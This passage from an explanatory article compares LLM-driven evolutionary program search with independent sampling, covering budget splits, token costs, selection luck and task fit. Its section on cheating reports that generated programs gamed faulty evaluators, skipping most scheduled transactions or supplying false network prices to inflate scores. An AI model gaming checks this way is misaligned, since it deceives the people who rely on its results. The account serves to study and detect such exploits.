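Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine mathematical problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. It did better than independent sampling on both the mathematical problems and the machine-learning competitions, which suggests that showing a model earlier programs is useful. Choosing those programs by score did not add a clear benefit.

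The comparison has two weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per mathematical problem, so an unlucky run could change the count. ShinkaEvolve also divided its requests between a strong Gemini model and two cheaper ones, while the simple methods used only the strong model. This difference may explain some of the results.

The researchers also examined ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing, which includes expert advice such as which optimisation routines to use and where to put larger circles. ShinkaEvolve found the best result in all three runs with this prompt, compared with one of three when the prompt contained little advice. This is weak evidence, because if four of six runs succeed and the prompt makes no difference, there is a 20% chance that all three runs with the expert prompt are among the four. Even so, the result shows why competing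 methods should receive the same prompt.

### What the search is allowed to change

One of the nine problems is to lower a bound in an uncertainty inequality. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods each lowered it to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had under the old one. People had to devise the new formulation because none of the methods could change it.

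Neural architecture search offers a similar example. An evolutionary algorithm tried 500 networks from a standard human-designed set and found one with 71.84% accuracy on a set of small images. Random search reached 71.04%. The best network in the set scores 73.51%, so no method confined to the set could exceed that. Yoshimura and colleagues reached 76.52% after trying only 100 networks, because their system could build networks outside the set.

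### Many short runs or a few long ones

Researchers can use a budget of 8,000 programs for one run of 8,000, 40 runs of 200, or anything in between. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied how this choice affects comparisons. They ran three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each system made 40 runs of 200 programs per task with the same language model. From these records, they calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and programs.

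The best way to divide the budget varied widely. On a task that involved scheduling work on language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 programs each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. This can happen when one method is reliable and another is erratic. Suppose method X always scores 5, while each run of method Y has a 90% chance of scoring 3 and a 10% chance of scoring 9. With one run each, X does better on average, by 5 to 3.6. With ten runs each, counting only the best score, Y does better on average, by about 6.9 to 5.

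Comparing one run of each method therefore measures something different from comparing the best of many runs. ShinkaEvolve's single runs on the nine mathematical problems, for example, don't show how it would have performed with the same $20 split among several shorter runs.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

When developers test whether evolution helps, they often let evolution and independent sampling generate the same number of programs. But a request to improve a program uses more tokens than a request for a new one, because its prompt contains the parent program and often several others. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same 600 runs, an evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000.

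If an evolved program uses 24,000 tokens and an independent sample uses 4,000, a budget of 1.2 million tokens is enough for 50 evolved programs or 300 samples. Comparing 50 of each would give independent sampling only a sixth of the tokens that evolution gets.

The researchers drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and repeated the comparison at equal token cost, after removing programs that had cheated. With GPT-5 mini, the main model, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and 23% to 28% in three. Independent sampling led by 1% in the remaining one. They also ran some of the tasks with two other models.

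| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Sending data between data centres | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| Scheduling language-model servers | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

The three large wins with GPT-5 mini were all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers explain this by saying that a good arrangement can be improved many times, so editing keeps helping. On the other tasks, a fresh sample from GPT-5 mini was usually almost as good as an edited solution.

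They call these margins lower bounds because the supply of independent samples ran out when evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded programs and was still improving. They think independent sampling had levelled off by then. This is convincing for circle packing, where the last doubling of the samples brought no improvement, but less convincing for sending data between data centres, where the last doubling still raised the score by 3.6%.

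Matching the methods on tokens instead of number of programs changed the results less than one might expect from the difference in tokens used per program. Without the cheating programs, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens. Independent sampling was already close in the first comparison, and the extra attempts it got in the second added little.

Percentages are also hard to compare between tasks. In circle packing, where the total is about 2.6, a 4% lead is about 0.1, while ShinkaEvolve's best result beat AlphaEvolve's by about 0.0001. A small percentage gain can therefore matter a lot to a mathematician looking for a record but not to someone who needs a workable schedule.

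With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead was 30%, and its lead on the data-centre task was more than 50%, compared with roughly a tie in the main experiment. The value of an evolutionary loop therefore depends on both the task and the model, and these experiments can't show how much such a loop would help newer models.

### Simpler loops and longer reasoning

Oved and colleagues discuss two other papers from 2026 that compare ways of spending computation. In *Hill sampling for test-time scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren argue that archives and elaborate frameworks are unnecessary, and that a system can instead sample edits to the best solution it has verified. Their argument supports a simpler loop rather than independent sampling, since every edit starts from an earlier success. They measured computation by elapsed time instead of tokens.

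Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada found that, for a fixed number of tokens, reasoning more deeply about each candidate worked better than producing more candidates. Their experiment covered one task, and both methods used evolution, so the result supports putting more reasoning into an evolutionary loop but doesn't show how either method would compare with independent sampling.

Gideoni and colleagues also cite Tsoukalas and others, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for proofs of open mathematical theorems and found that a very simple evolutionary system was competitive with AlphaEvolve. This makes it less likely that elaborate systems lose their advantage only when budgets are small.

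### How selection spreads cheating

The task of scheduling database transactions shows how an evolutionary search can take advantage of a faulty evaluator. Each program had to schedule three sets of 100 transactions, and its score was

1,000,000/(1 + total running time)

The best program that scheduled every transaction had a running time of 227, which gives a score of 4,386. One of AdaEvolve's programs scored 21,277, with a running time of 46, by scheduling one transaction from each set and leaving out the other 297. The evaluator accepted this because it checked that the scheduled transactions were valid and not repeated, but not that every transaction was included.

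A program that cheats has no effect on the next one in independent sampling, but in an evolutionary search its high score makes it a likely parent. Its children usually inherit the trick and score just as well, so they become parents too. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produces.

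Evolution can also approach this kind of exploit in steps, because the score rises as a program leaves out more work. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions and scored 4,973, more than any program that included every transaction. A mutation that left out a few more would have raised the score further.

Independent sampling prevents an exploit from spreading between programs, but a program that uses one can still be selected. Suppose one program in 1,000 uses an exploit. A set of 200 samples has an 18% chance of containing at least one such program, and a set of 8,000 is almost certain to contain one. If exploits produce the highest scores, a researcher who keeps the top-scoring program out of 8,000 will almost certainly keep one that uses an exploit.

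Small studies may miss a fault that large ones expose. In the study of run lengths, Oved and colleagues found the three-transaction schedule in only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. A researcher who made three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it.

The researchers reran the programs and counted only those that scheduled all 300 transactions. With this check, AdaEvolve's best score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling, and AdaEvolve no longer ranked first among the three systems.

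Other faults were harder to detect. On the data-centre task, some programs supplied false prices for sending data, and the evaluator used those prices to calculate the cost. Rerunning the programs gave the same false result. The researchers found the fault only by comparing each program's description of the network with the real one.

No exploits were found in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem. The evaluators for both tasks check the submitted arrangement directly. For example, the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle.

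### How selection rewards luck

A candidate can also win because its test result happened to be too high. Suppose 50 versions of an agent all have a true accuracy of 30%, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best measured accuracy will be about 37% on average.

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in scaffolds designed to answer competition mathematics questions. Lange and colleagues had reported that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold did better than majority voting, which asks a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues tested scaffolds on questions from a later year, the accuracy of every automatically designed scaffold, including those from independent sampling, fell by more than 10%. The accuracy of majority voting fell by about 5%, leaving it more accurate than the designed scaffolds.

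The researchers then tested each scaffold ten times. In a single comparison, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, so neither method had an advantage. Selecting scaffolds more carefully helped more than changing the search method. When the researchers gave the most promising candidates extra tests before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

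### Which tasks favour which method

Blind mutation suits tasks with quick, exact tests and a score that includes everything the user wants. In the search for quantum codes, a computer could calculate k quickly and exactly, and the genetic algorithm got close to the maximum with 14,000 evaluations. But the score left out distance, which the user also wanted. Knowledge can sometimes make up for such an omission, though adding the missing requirement to the score is more reliable.

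Random choices also work well when a system has many working parts to choose from and its model keeps choosing a few familiar ones, as in the search for network designs. If the system can run only a few trials, the model's choices are more useful because they bring faster gains at the start.

Independent sampling is a good choice when a model can write a nearly optimal program from the problem description alone. It is also fast. On the nine mathematical problems, the simple methods took one to three hours each, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

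An evolutionary loop is most useful when a good solution takes many successive improvements. The Heilbronn problem is the clearest example. Oved and colleagues found that evolution had a large lead on it with both models they tried. In the comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling came last on it, behind ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling. Building on earlier programs may also help when most programs written from scratch fail. Only about 1,600 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 8,000 independent attempts at the Heilbronn problem produced a valid program, compared with about 6,000 for circle packing.

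A small trial can indicate which kind of task it is. The shop's owner could ask a model for 200 independent sorting routines, then use the same number of tokens to edit the best few. If the edits produce a much faster routine, a longer evolutionary search is probably worth running. If they don't, the owner could use the rest of the budget for more samples, better tests, or letting the program change something it couldn't change before.
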